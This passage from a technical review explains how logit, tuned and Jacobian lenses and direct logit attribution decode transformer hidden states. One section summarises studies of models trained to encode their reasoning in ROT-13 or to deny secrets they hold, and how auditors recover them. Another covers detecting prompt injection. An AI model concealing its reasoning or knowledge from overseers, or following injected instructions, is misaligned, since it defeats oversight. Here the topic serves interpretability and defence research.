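Despite these problems, researchers still use the lens widely, mostly on the upper layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracked the probability of a target word through 28 layers. The probability stayed near zero up to layer 21, and the prompts where the instruction failed separated from those where it worked only in layers 22 to 27. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) asked models to judge news items by answering A or B, and found that the top token in middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of either letter.

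However, a token can climb from rank 50,000 to rank 100 while its probability stays too small to see on a plot, because softmax spreads the total probability over the whole vocabulary. Ranks or differences between logits would show the climb. Another option is to compare only the possible answers. The news study did this in a second version of its measurement and found similar results for all the large effects.

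Several recent experiments have found real models behaving like the two-layer example, with the right answer ahead in the middle layers and behind at the end. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, classification prompts whose example labels led it to a wrong answer. The lens gave the correct answer nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but 0% of the time by layer 14. In a control condition, the rate fell to 49%, so the misleading labels account for only part of the drop.

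The lens alone can't establish that the middle-layer answer affected the computation. *In-Context Fixation* therefore also used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Patching the five most influential layers recovered 89.2% of the difference between the two conditions. This supports the location that the lens suggested, without relying on the unembedding to interpret a middle layer.

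*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence. It tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on how often a letter occurs in a word, where the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3. Most of the models did little better than guessing. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, could recover the count at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers. On prompts that Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, the lens showed the final layer raising the probability of "1", its usual answer, by about 30 percentage points. The corresponding increase in Llama-3.2-3B was about 7 points.

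Datta and colleagues describe this as late layers suppressing the correct answer. They measured the probability of the model's actual answer minus that of the correct one, only on prompts the model got wrong. This difference must end up positive on those prompts, so some increase across the layers is unsurprising, but it is informative that the increase comes so late. Patching gave some independent support, since restoring one late attention head in Qwen to its output on the uncorrupted prompt made the score worse.

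### Information that the output leaves out

The logit lens can reveal words that a model doesn't write, as well as rough drafts of its output. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model that they had trained to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. The next token was always a piece of scrambled text, but in the intermediate-to-late layers the lens gave the English word that the model was about to encode, most reliably around layer 58.

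They then built a procedure that reconstructs the reasoning without knowing the cipher. It takes the top token at each position, drops repeats, and has a small language model turn the result into readable English. A larger model graded the reconstructions against the true text. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and keeping only tokens with high logits improved the score further. The fine-tuning was light and used translations of the model's own earlier reasoning, so it may have left the model's English representations in place. Fang and Marks acknowledge that a code that emerged from reinforcement learning might not map onto English words as neatly.

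In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used models whose replies could conceal a secret completely, whereas a cipher still contains the message. They trained Gemma 2 9B either to give hints about a secret word or to act on the user's gender, and Llama 3.3 70B to follow an encoded instruction. They also trained all of the models to deny or withhold what they knew. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from a conversation, with or without the top tokens from the logit lens.

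On ordinary prompts, the lens tokens significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Tokens from the same models before the secret training did not help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original Llama could already partly decode. This control rules out the possibility that any list of related words would have helped.

Prompts that asked for the secret directly were a harder test because a refusal contains no clue. The lens still helped with the gender and the encoded instruction, but barely with the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, which would leave nothing in the hidden state to decode. Starting the model's reply for it, with words such as "My secret is", worked better than the lens and succeeded over 90% of the time in two of the three settings. In an earlier draft, the lens looked more effective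 on the secret word because the model had been trained without unrelated conversations, which left traces of the secret in its activations even when the secret was irrelevant.

"Absent from the output" has to mean absent from the generated text. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a certain object was in an image and trained probes on various parts of the computation. Probes on the hidden states recovered almost everything about the scene. Probes on the highest final logits also recovered properties the question didn't mention, such as an object's material, about as well as probes on tuned lens readings did. Some of what a lens finds in the middle of a network is still present in the final logits and is lost only when the program picks one token.

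### Does it show only what resembles a next-token guess?

For GPT-2, the logit lens computes 50,257 dot products with the normalised hidden state, a vector of 1,600 coordinates. As long as the unembedding rows span all 1,600 dimensions, one can solve these equations and recover that vector exactly, so the full set of logits loses only what normalisation removes, such as the state's overall length. A common objection, that the lens forces every hidden state into the form of a next-token prediction and so misses whatever the model represents in another form, is therefore not literally true of the full set.

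People usually read only the top ten or so of the 50,257 logits, though, and here the objection has force. A direction that lines up with one token's row puts that token near the top, while a direction that lies between many rows shifts thousands of logits a little and may leave the top ten unchanged. Multi-token words cause a similar problem, because the lens scores only single tokens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* uses the first token of such a word as a stand-in, which can't distinguish the word from others that start with the same token.

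The lens finds tokens whose unembedding vectors align with the current state, whether or not those tokens are candidates for the next position. The English words in the cipher experiment were not candidates, and neither were the words that indicated the user's gender while the model was refusing to answer. The lens can therefore reveal more than a draft of the output, but only content that lies along the directions of individual tokens.

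If the logit lens doesn't show a piece of information, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) altered a model's hidden states at an early layer and tested whether the model could report where the change was. Attention heads at layer 3 already identified the location with 100% accuracy, but the correct answer emerged only gradually in the lens, between layers 4 and 20.

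A clear reading doesn't prove that the model uses the information it shows, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the lens correlational for this reason. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a workshop where philosophy students tried the lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One student wrote a list of word pairs, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:", and found "steward" ranked highly at several intermediate points before the model's final prediction of "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The word's high rank shows that the hidden state pointed towards a stereotype that never reached the output. Testing whether that part of the state influenced the answer would require changing it and running the remaining layers again.

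## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens: correcting for later layers

The logit lens replaces everything the later layers write with zero, while two newer methods replace it with an estimate. The tuned lens learns its estimate by matching the model's final predictions on a large amount of text, and the Jacobian lens computes one from the derivatives of the later layers. Both produce one matrix per layer, but the matrices can differ a good deal because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, whereas the Jacobian lens measures how a hidden state affects that output.

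### A constant, then a matrix

Belrose and colleagues arrive at the tuned lens in two steps. The first adds a learned vector b_l, which stands in for the average of the later writes that the logit lens omits:

debiased lens_l = W_U · Norm(h_l + b_l)

If layer 2 of the two-layer example always writes (1, −0.5), setting b_1 to that vector and adding it to the state (1, 2) gives the final state, (2, 1.5). If the write varies from one input to the next, a constant b_1 can remove the average error but not the variation around it.

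A constant can't correct for a change of basis, and Belrose and colleagues found signs that the basis does change with depth. They compared the covariance matrices of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies over many inputs and which coordinates vary together. Two coordinates with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Once they removed those two, the similarity between layers fell smoothly as the distance between them grew, and the final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, a pattern they call representational drift.

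Covariance is only an indirect sign of a change of basis. If the states vary equally in all directions, rotating them by 90 degrees leaves their covariance unchanged, even though every direction now has a different meaning. A layer can also change the covariance by adding something new to the shared vector, without moving anything that was already there.

The second step multiplies the state by a learned matrix A_l, which can map the basis of layer l to the final one:

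tuned lens_l = W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues call A_l and b_l together the translator for layer l. In the rotated version of the two-layer network, the state after layer 1 is (2, −1). A matrix that reverses the quarter turn sends it to (1, 2), and adding (1, −0.5) gives the final state, (2, 1.5). This works on every input as long as layer 2 always adds (1, −0.5) after turning the state back.

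### Training the translators

The model's own weights stay fixed during training. For each layer, the procedure looks for the translator that minimises the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution:

E[ KL( p_final ‖ p_lens ) ]

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, even where the actual text continues differently. Training therefore doesn't reward it for predicting the correct word when the model gets it wrong. A probe trained on the correct next word would benefit from any useful information in the hidden state, including information that the model never uses.

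In the 2023 recipe, each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of gradient descent with 262,144 tokens per step, or about 66 million tokens. Where possible, Belrose and colleagues took the text from the validation set of the model's own training data, and they kept a separate part for testing. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

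Keeping the model's unembedding also makes the lens smaller. For the largest GPT-2, each layer's translator matrix has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, about 2.6 million, while a separate unembedding would have about 80 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues report that training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and larger batches, and often still gave worse predictions.

### Better predictions, and where they help

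The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested, with up to 20 billion parameters. It gave sensible predictions in the layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens fails, and its average token probabilities were much closer to the model's. Training was bound to bring some improvement, since it starts from the logit lens and reduces its divergence from the final output. In a more informative test on BLOOM-560M, the translator substantially lowered perplexity whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer, as the extended logit lens does.

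Belrose and colleagues also tested whether neighbouring layers use similar bases by applying the translator for one layer to the states of another. In Pythia 12B, the prediction loss usually rose only slightly for nearby layers. Across pairs of layers, the rise had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of their covariance matrices, so translators generally transferred worst between layers with very different covariances. Drift therefore affects decoding, but it is gradual enough that translators for adjacent layers are nearly interchangeable. Because of the two outlier coordinates, a translator trained on a layer that has them did worse on a layer without them than the other way round.

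Translators also transfer to fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues trained one set on LLaMA 13B, applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared the results with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the LLaMA translators' divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, they found no significant difference. Fine-tuning evidently preserved most of what the translators rely on.

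The tuned lens allows some earlier experiments to be repeated on models that the logit lens can't decode. When a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, the middle layers of some models give better answers than the final layer. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, whose accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance at the end. They also used both lenses to measure how many layers it takes for a model's top answer to stop changing. On eight of eleven tasks, the tuned lens's layer count correlated better than the logit lens's with how long the model had taken to learn each example in training.

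Another application was detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model receives. Belrose and colleagues told Pythia 12B to ignore its task and print a wrong answer. They used the tuned lens to read the probability of each possible answer after every layer, then gave these probabilities to outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and it was usually worse with the logit lens. But a simple distance measure on the middle layer's hidden states did as well as the tuned lens on most tasks, better on two and worse on only one, so one can detect the attack without decoding hidden states into words.

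Two later comparisons found little advantage for the tuned lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can help explain a closed one, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an exploratory check on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million visual tokens, the vectors through which a language model receives an image. The share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points in one of four model pairs and fell in the other three. The translators learn to match the model's predicted next token, which may have little to do with what an image patch shows.

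### What the tuned lens requires of a network

The tuned lens's translator is trained to turn the vector h_l at layer l into a prediction that matches the model's output. The training objective does not include how the later layers change that vector. If the final state is A h_l + b for some fixed A and b, the lens can reproduce the output exactly, whether the later layers add to the vector, rotate it or overwrite it.

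The tuned lens therefore doesn't need the exact sum, nor does it need a shared basis if the change of basis is the same linear map on every input. The later writes can also be large. Suppose layer 2 writes C h_1 + d, with a fixed matrix C and a fixed vector d. The final state is then (I + C) h_1 + d, so a translator with A = I + C and b = d is exact however large C is. The lens can also work with some nonlinearity, because the final normalisation removes the vector's length and the translator only needs to get the direction right.

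Belrose and colleagues cite work on model stitching that supports this argument. Stitching connects the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another. An affine map between them is enough to keep most of the performance, even though the networks were trained separately and never shared a running sum.

Addition alone doesn't make later layers predictable, either. A translator's only input is the hidden state at one position, but attention can bring in information from other positions. Suppose layer 2 writes (1, −0.5) after half of all texts and (−1, 0.5) after the other half, and nothing in h_1 indicates which it will be. The average write is zero, so knowing it doesn't help. No translator can predict the network's output from h_1, even though the layers' writes add exactly.

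In practice, additive networks may still be easier to fit. A translator starts at the identity, and *LatentLens* notes that weight decay pulls it back there during training. The identity is a good first guess if the later layers mostly carry the state forward. In a network that replaces its state at every layer, 250 training steps might not be enough to find a suitable matrix, even if one exists. Belrose and colleagues did not test this. They designed the lens mainly for pre-norm transformers and left out OPT-350M because it normalises the running sum.

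### Whether a translator reads an answer or computes it

A translator can learn to compute some of what the later layers compute. For example, a hidden state might contain the directions for "France" and "capital city", which a later layer combines to get "Paris". The translator's matrix could map the first direction to higher logits for all words connected with France and the second to higher logits for all capitals. "Paris" would get both increases and could end up with the highest logit. The lens would then show "Paris" at a layer where the model had not yet combined the two directions.

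Training the translator on the model's own output doesn't prevent this. Finding answers that the model misses no longer lowers the loss, but predicting what the model will do still does.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changes the lens's output most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. To remove a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with that component's average over the data, since using zero could create states the network never encounters. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers.

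At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

A second test, stimulus-response alignment, measured whether altering the state changes the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten directions with the most influence on the lens and replaced the state's values along them with values from another text. They compared the change in the lens's log-probabilities with the change in the model's, giving more weight to likely tokens. The changes agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than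 for the logit lens.

Both results are good evidence against a translator that relies on a coincidence. If two features always occur together and the model uses only one, a trained map could use the other. Removing that other feature would then affect the lens but not the model. But the tests can't show whether the lens reads "Paris" or computes it, because removing "France" would make both the lens and the model lose "Paris" in much the same way. Telling these apart would require checking, on prompts with a known intermediate step, whether the lens shows that step or goes straight to the answer.

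### The Jacobian lens as an averaged derivative

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) replaced the trained map with a derivative. They were looking for words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. The title refers to a theory of consciousness from neuroscience, but one can use the Jacobian lens without accepting the comparison.

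A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of a very small change in coordinate j of the current one. A change at position t can also affect later positions through attention, so Gurnee and colleagues average over every position t' from t onwards, as well as over all starting positions and a thousand passages of 128 tokens:

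J_l = E[ ∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t) ]

Jacobian lens_l = W_U · Norm(J_l h_l)

The Jacobian lens averages the derivative across prompts because the derivative on a single prompt reflects both a direction's general tendency to produce a word and its particular use in that context.

In an additive network, the derivative at a single position has a simple form:

∂h_L/∂h_l = I + ∂F_l(h_l)/∂h_l + … + ∂F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))/∂h_l

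The identity I appears because the network carries h_l forward unchanged. Each other term measures how a change in h_l affects what one later layer adds. The logit lens is the special case J_l = I, so it leaves out all the other terms. The effects on later positions contain no identity term, because a state can reach another position only through attention.

The Jacobian lens doesn't need plain addition either, because the derivative it uses exists in any differentiable network. With other fixed carry maps, the product of the later maps replaces the identity.

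The lens has no constant term. If layer 2 always writes (1, −0.5), that write doesn't respond to the state at all, and its derivative is zero. In the rotated network, however, layer 2 also turns the state back, and the derivative includes this rotation. Assuming a constant write by layer 2, the three lenses give the following results after layer 1:

| Lens | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
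| Logit lens | (1, 2), A at 27% | (2, −1), A at 95% |
| Jacobian lens | (1, 2), A at 27% | (1, 2), A at 27% |
| Tuned lens | (2, 1.5), A at 62% | (2, 1.5), A at 62% |

The Jacobian lens shows what the state contributes, expressed in the final basis, while the tuned lens shows what the network will output. Both results are correct, and in this example they differ by exactly the constant that layer 2 adds.

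The average derivative J_l is only an approximation on any particular input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) instead took the derivative at a single input with frozen coefficients. Multiplying this derivative by the input embeddings reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary derivative at the same input did not reproduce it. One reason is normalisation, which makes a pre-norm sublayer's derivative in the direction of h zero even when the sublayer's write is large. Golden's matrices are nearly exact, but each holds for only one input, whereas J_l is used for all inputs.

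Computing J_l takes one backward pass per coordinate of the hidden state for each passage, though these passes can run in batches. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten passages were enough to beat both other lenses, and a thousand did only modestly better. The results changed little when the researchers held attention weights fixed or took the median instead of the mean. By default they measure the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readings. They suspect that the last layer specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities.

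### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues collected six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate word that appeared neither in the input nor as the predicted output. They included questions that require two facts, multi-step arithmetic, and lines of verse that have to end in a rhyme. They scored each lens by how high it ranked the intermediate word at its best layer. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six, beating the logit lens by a small margin on two and a large margin on the other four.

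The tuned lens ranked last. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only word fragments in the first 58% of the network's depth, then "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38% onwards. Some intermediate words appeared lower in its list, so looking only at the top token overstates how much the tuned lens misses.

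The objection predicts this behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as skipping ahead to the output, and attribute it to an objective that rewards correlation instead of causal effect. For example, suppose a coordinate x is always 1 or −1, and a later layer adds 1 or −1 to it, matching its sign. A translator can learn to double x, which predicts the final value perfectly. But a slight change in x doesn't change what the later layer adds, so the derivative of that addition is zero and the Jacobian lens leaves x as it is.

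The Jacobian lens can also include later computation. If the later layer responds smoothly to x, the derivative includes that response. In the Paris example, a lookup that is close to linear would appear in J_l just as it would in a translator. The lens leaves out later computation only to the extent that small changes in x don't affect it, or that the effects cancel in the average.

Interventions on the model also support the Jacobian lens. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate word on two-fact questions, and the model's output changed about twice as much with the Jacobian lens's direction as with either of the other lenses' directions. In models of three sizes, exchanging one intermediate word for another also produced the corresponding new answer substantially more often with the Jacobian lens.

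On next-token prediction, the order was reversed. The tuned lens was closest to the model's output at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was further from it than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't count this as a defect, since they didn't design the Jacobian lens to predict the output. Similarly, the tuned lens's low score on intermediate words isn't a defect, since it was trained to predict the output. Gurnee and colleagues also chose the side-by-side example prompts to illustrate the other lenses' weaknesses. The tuned lens is still preferable for finding out when a model's prediction settles.

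The comparison also showed that the translator's matrix had almost no effect in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The token directions of the tuned lens and the logit lens had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 there, and the two lenses gave almost identical readings when the researchers removed the constant b_l. The tuned lens's better early predictions therefore came from b_l, which is the same for every input. This makes low perplexity in early layers poor evidence that those layers contain a prediction.

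No lens gave meaningful readings in that part of the network. Barez and colleagues put the Jacobian lens's useful range at roughly 38–92% of this model's depth. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens useful in practice, and they think it shows much of the same content in the layers where it works.

### Tests on open models

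Small replications soon found similar differences on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tested Gemma-3-4b-pt, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

*JLence*, a personal software project, reimplemented the Jacobian lens for two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" just behind it, while the logit lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 31. This result doesn't show whether the model had already found the answer by layer 25 or whether J_l converts "France" into "Paris".

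The advantage seems to depend on the model's size. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens matched at least as often as the Jacobian lens. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. This differs from the result on Claude, where the Jacobian lens was the worst predictor, and four models from two families are too few to explain why. The project also failed to reproduce the claim that removing the lens's directions harms reasoning selectively. In the 9-billion-parameter model, removing those directions reduced multi-step reasoning performance by 35.6%, while removing random directions reduced it by 31.8%.

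Sometimes the gain over the logit lens depends only on the cut-off. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that Minerva-7B holds but does not give, and counted a correct token only if it ranked in the top ten. The logit lens missed four cases that the Jacobian lens detected. In those four, the correct token ranked 8th or 9th under the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens, so a top-25 cut-off would have included it under both.

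*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), the most detailed independent test so far, used the lenses' directions to edit Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model. One experiment added a chosen word's direction to the hidden state at the last position to try to make the model output that word. The logit lens's direction worked on at least 90% of items from layers 6–8 onwards, depending on the task. The Jacobian lens's direction reached that level only at layers 22–30.

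Addition explains this difference, because the logit lens's direction is the word's row of the unembedding matrix, and the running sum can carry that row to the final layer almost unchanged. But the added vector was as long as the hidden state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally writes words this way in early layers.

When Zahedi and colleagues instead changed a fact that the model had to use, the Jacobian lens did better. On questions about capitals, they replaced one country's direction with another's at the position where the first country appeared in the prompt. At layer 20, the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs with the Jacobian lens's directions, compared with 2% with the logit lens's. On questions about which company makes a product, the rates at layer 21 were 45% and 16%.

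The same study also found that the model didn't always use information the lens could read. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the lens could read the state both at the city's name and at the position where the model answers. Replacing the state with another at the city's name could change the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model didn't use the state information at the answer position. Even a lens built from derivatives can't establish what matters on a particular prompt, because the derivatives are averages over other texts.

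Averaging also seems to hide some words. When the task was to give an antonym or a French translation, neither lens's directions worked for more than 7% of pairs. Copying the whole hidden state from a prompt with the new word succeeded 80–88% of the time, so the hidden state did contain the information. At layer 4, the Jacobian lens ranked these words only around 200th at their own positions, and words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that a country's name affects later text in a consistent way, while a word like "flat", with 24 senses, does so only after the context has made clear which sense applies.

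*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses a variant of the Jacobian lens that averages differently. It sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the eight with separate weights, so that kinds of context no longer dominate the result just because they are common.

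## Direct logit attribution: splitting a prediction among layers

The three lenses decode a hidden state as a whole, so they can't separate what one layer wrote from what was already there. Direct logit attribution starts from the finished sum and scores each write separately. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, A's logit is the dot product of A's row of the unembedding, u_A, with the final hidden state. That state is the embedding plus every layer's write, so the dot product splits into one term for each:

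logit_A = u_A · h_0 + u_A · F_0(h_0) + … + u_A · F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

Each term is one write's contribution to A's logit. Using u_A − u_B instead of u_A gives the contributions to A's lead over B. In the two-layer example this direction is (1, −1), and the lead splits into

0.5 = 1 (embedding) − 2 (layer 1) + 1.5 (layer 2)

Without normalisation, these are also the steps between successive logit lens readings. The calculation needs one ordinary run of the model and no training.

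### Heads, neurons and input positions

A layer's write is itself a sum, so the same dot product also works on its parts. Suppose layer 1 has two attention heads, which wrote (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1.5). Their contributions to A's lead are +0.5 and −2.5. The layer's total is −2, even though the first head raised A's lead.

A head's output is a weighted sum over input positions, so one can also trace its contribution to particular earlier tokens. An MLP's output splits into one term per neuron. These finer splits take the attention weights and neuron activations from the run as given and don't explain why they have those values.

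*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) split predictions among attention heads to trace errors in GPT-2 Small. The model had to predict the third letter of an acronym and was especially prone to errors when that letter was A or S. Projecting each head's output onto a difference between letters pointed to head 10.10 as the main source of the errors. Earlier steps of the analysis had found that this head was one of three responsible for the task.

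### The frozen scale of the final normalisation

Real models normalise the final state before unembedding it. Many current models use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size σ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With the gains in a diagonal matrix G,

logit_A = u_A · G h_L / σ(h_L), where σ(h) = √((h_1² + … + h_d²) / d)

The size σ depends on all the writes together, so the logit is no longer linear in them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, restore linearity by fixing σ at the value it took in the run. A write w then contributes

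u_A · G w / σ(h_L)

and the contributions again add up exactly to the logit. Layer normalisation takes two more steps. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which is a linear operation, so one can apply it to each write separately. It also adds a learned shift, which produces a constant that belongs to no layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, carry this constant as a separate term.

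All contributions have the same divisor, so freezing it can't change their signs or order. But freezing it ignores how each write changes the divisor itself. If the two-layer network ended with RMS normalisation (with gains of 1), σ would be 1.77 for the final state (2, 1.5). A's lead would be 0.28 and layer 1's contribution −1.13, so the attribution implies a lead of 1.41 without layer 1's write. The actual lead would be 1.71, even if layer 2's write stayed the same, because the remaining sum (2, −0.5) is shorter and the model divides it by only 1.46.

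*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the gap between attribution and the direct effect disappears in GPT-2 models fine-tuned to run without normalisation.

### Why researchers compare two tokens

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a write that adds 3 to every token's logit appears to support each token but doesn't change the prediction. Subtracting a rival token's logit removes this common increase. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, instead subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, which also removes the increase but doesn't require picking a rival.

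A component's contribution to the answer's lead depends on which rival token is chosen. Suppose a model answers "Paris", and one head raises the logits of all capital cities equally. The head contributes nothing to the lead over "London", but it may contribute a lot to the lead over "the". Both results are correct, because the head can help the model name a capital without affecting which capital it names.

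Comparing two tokens also makes experiments less sensitive to the final scale. Suppose A's logit is 15 and B's is 14, and researchers remove a write that contributes nothing to either logit. If removing it makes the final divisor 2% smaller, both logits grow by about 2%. A's logit rises by 0.3, which looks like a real effect, but its lead over B rises by only 0.02.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed the components that contributed most to the predicted token and compared the change in that token's logit with the change in its lead over the strongest rival token. The two measures typically disagreed about the direction of the effect in 3% of cases in a 12-layer model that Oskin trained using GPT-2's design, and in up to 45% of cases in some other models. In the released GPT-2, removing the components that supported the predicted token raised its logit on balance.

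### Direct effect and total effect

A write can influence the prediction by going straight to the unembedding, or by changing what later layers write. For a head's output a, Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts this in one line:

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

where R stands for everything the rest of the network adds. Wendler calls the two terms the direct and the indirect effect. The second label is a little loose, since R(a) also contains writes that would have been the same without a. The influence that a has through later layers is only the part of R(a) that changes when a changes.

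McGrath and colleagues define direct and total effects by intervention. The direct effect of changing a write is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later components' outputs can change too. Replacing a write with zeros while freezing the final scale has a direct effect equal to the write's contribution with its sign reversed, so attribution measures direct effects without an intervention. Only components at the last position can directly affect the next token's logit, because information from earlier positions must first pass through an attention head.

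Researchers measure a component's total effect by ablating it, which means replacing its output and rerunning the remaining layers. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation).

The two-layer example showed layer 2's output for only one input. Suppose layer 2 writes (1, −y/4), where y is the second coordinate of the state it receives. With layer 1 in place, y is 2 and layer 2 writes (1, −0.5), as before. Without layer 1, y is 0 and layer 2 writes (1, 0), so the final state is (2, 0) and A leads by 2. Removing layer 1 has a direct effect of +2 on A's lead but a total effect of only +1.5, because layer 2 cancels a quarter of what layer 1 writes.

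McGrath and colleagues use an even simpler model to show how far the two can diverge. One component writes a number x, and a later component adds another number. With x = 2, three kinds of later component give the following outputs:

| Later component | Contributions in the normal run | Output | Output after removing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't respond to x | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Erases x | 2 and −2 | 0 | 0 |
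| Replaces x if it is missing | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

The attribution for x is 2 in every row, but removing x changes the output only in the first. Erasure shows up as a −2 in the full list of contributions. But a component that contributes only when x is missing adds nothing in the normal run, so no attribution of that run can reveal it.

### A head whose output later heads remove

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small GPT-2-style model with four layers and hidden states of 512 coordinates. To measure how much of a write b is still present in a later state a, they used the projection ratio

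PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 while the write is fully present and 0 when the state has no component left in its direction.

On 300 samples of the model's training text, the ratio for one head in the first layer stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention sublayer. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer consistently wrote in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

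The erasure could have been a coincidence, with both sets of heads responding separately to the same text. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values. With it removed, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure is a response to what the first head wrote.

They then measured the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples. The first head's contribution to this difference had a correlation of −0.702 with the part of the erasing heads' contribution that depended on the first head. For every logit that the first head added, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average.

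For the adversarial examples, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with the first head's output, and wrote four prompts that make one of these tokens the natural next word. One prompt says that something is in the cupboard, either on the top or on the …, and the model correctly predicts "bottom". By direct logit attribution, the first head contributes substantially to the lead of "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers gave this head input from 300 unrelated texts, its contribution barely changed, while the contributions of the four other heads with the highest scores on each prompt changed greatly under the same test.

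Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. Strictly speaking it does, because its output is one of the terms in the final sum. But it adds about the same amount in favour of "bottom" whatever the text, and later heads usually cancel most of it, so its score doesn't explain why the model chose "bottom" here. The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with activation patching. Treating the head and the later heads that erase its output as one term would also help, and the attribution would remain exact. The study covers one head in one small model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

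### The Hydra effect

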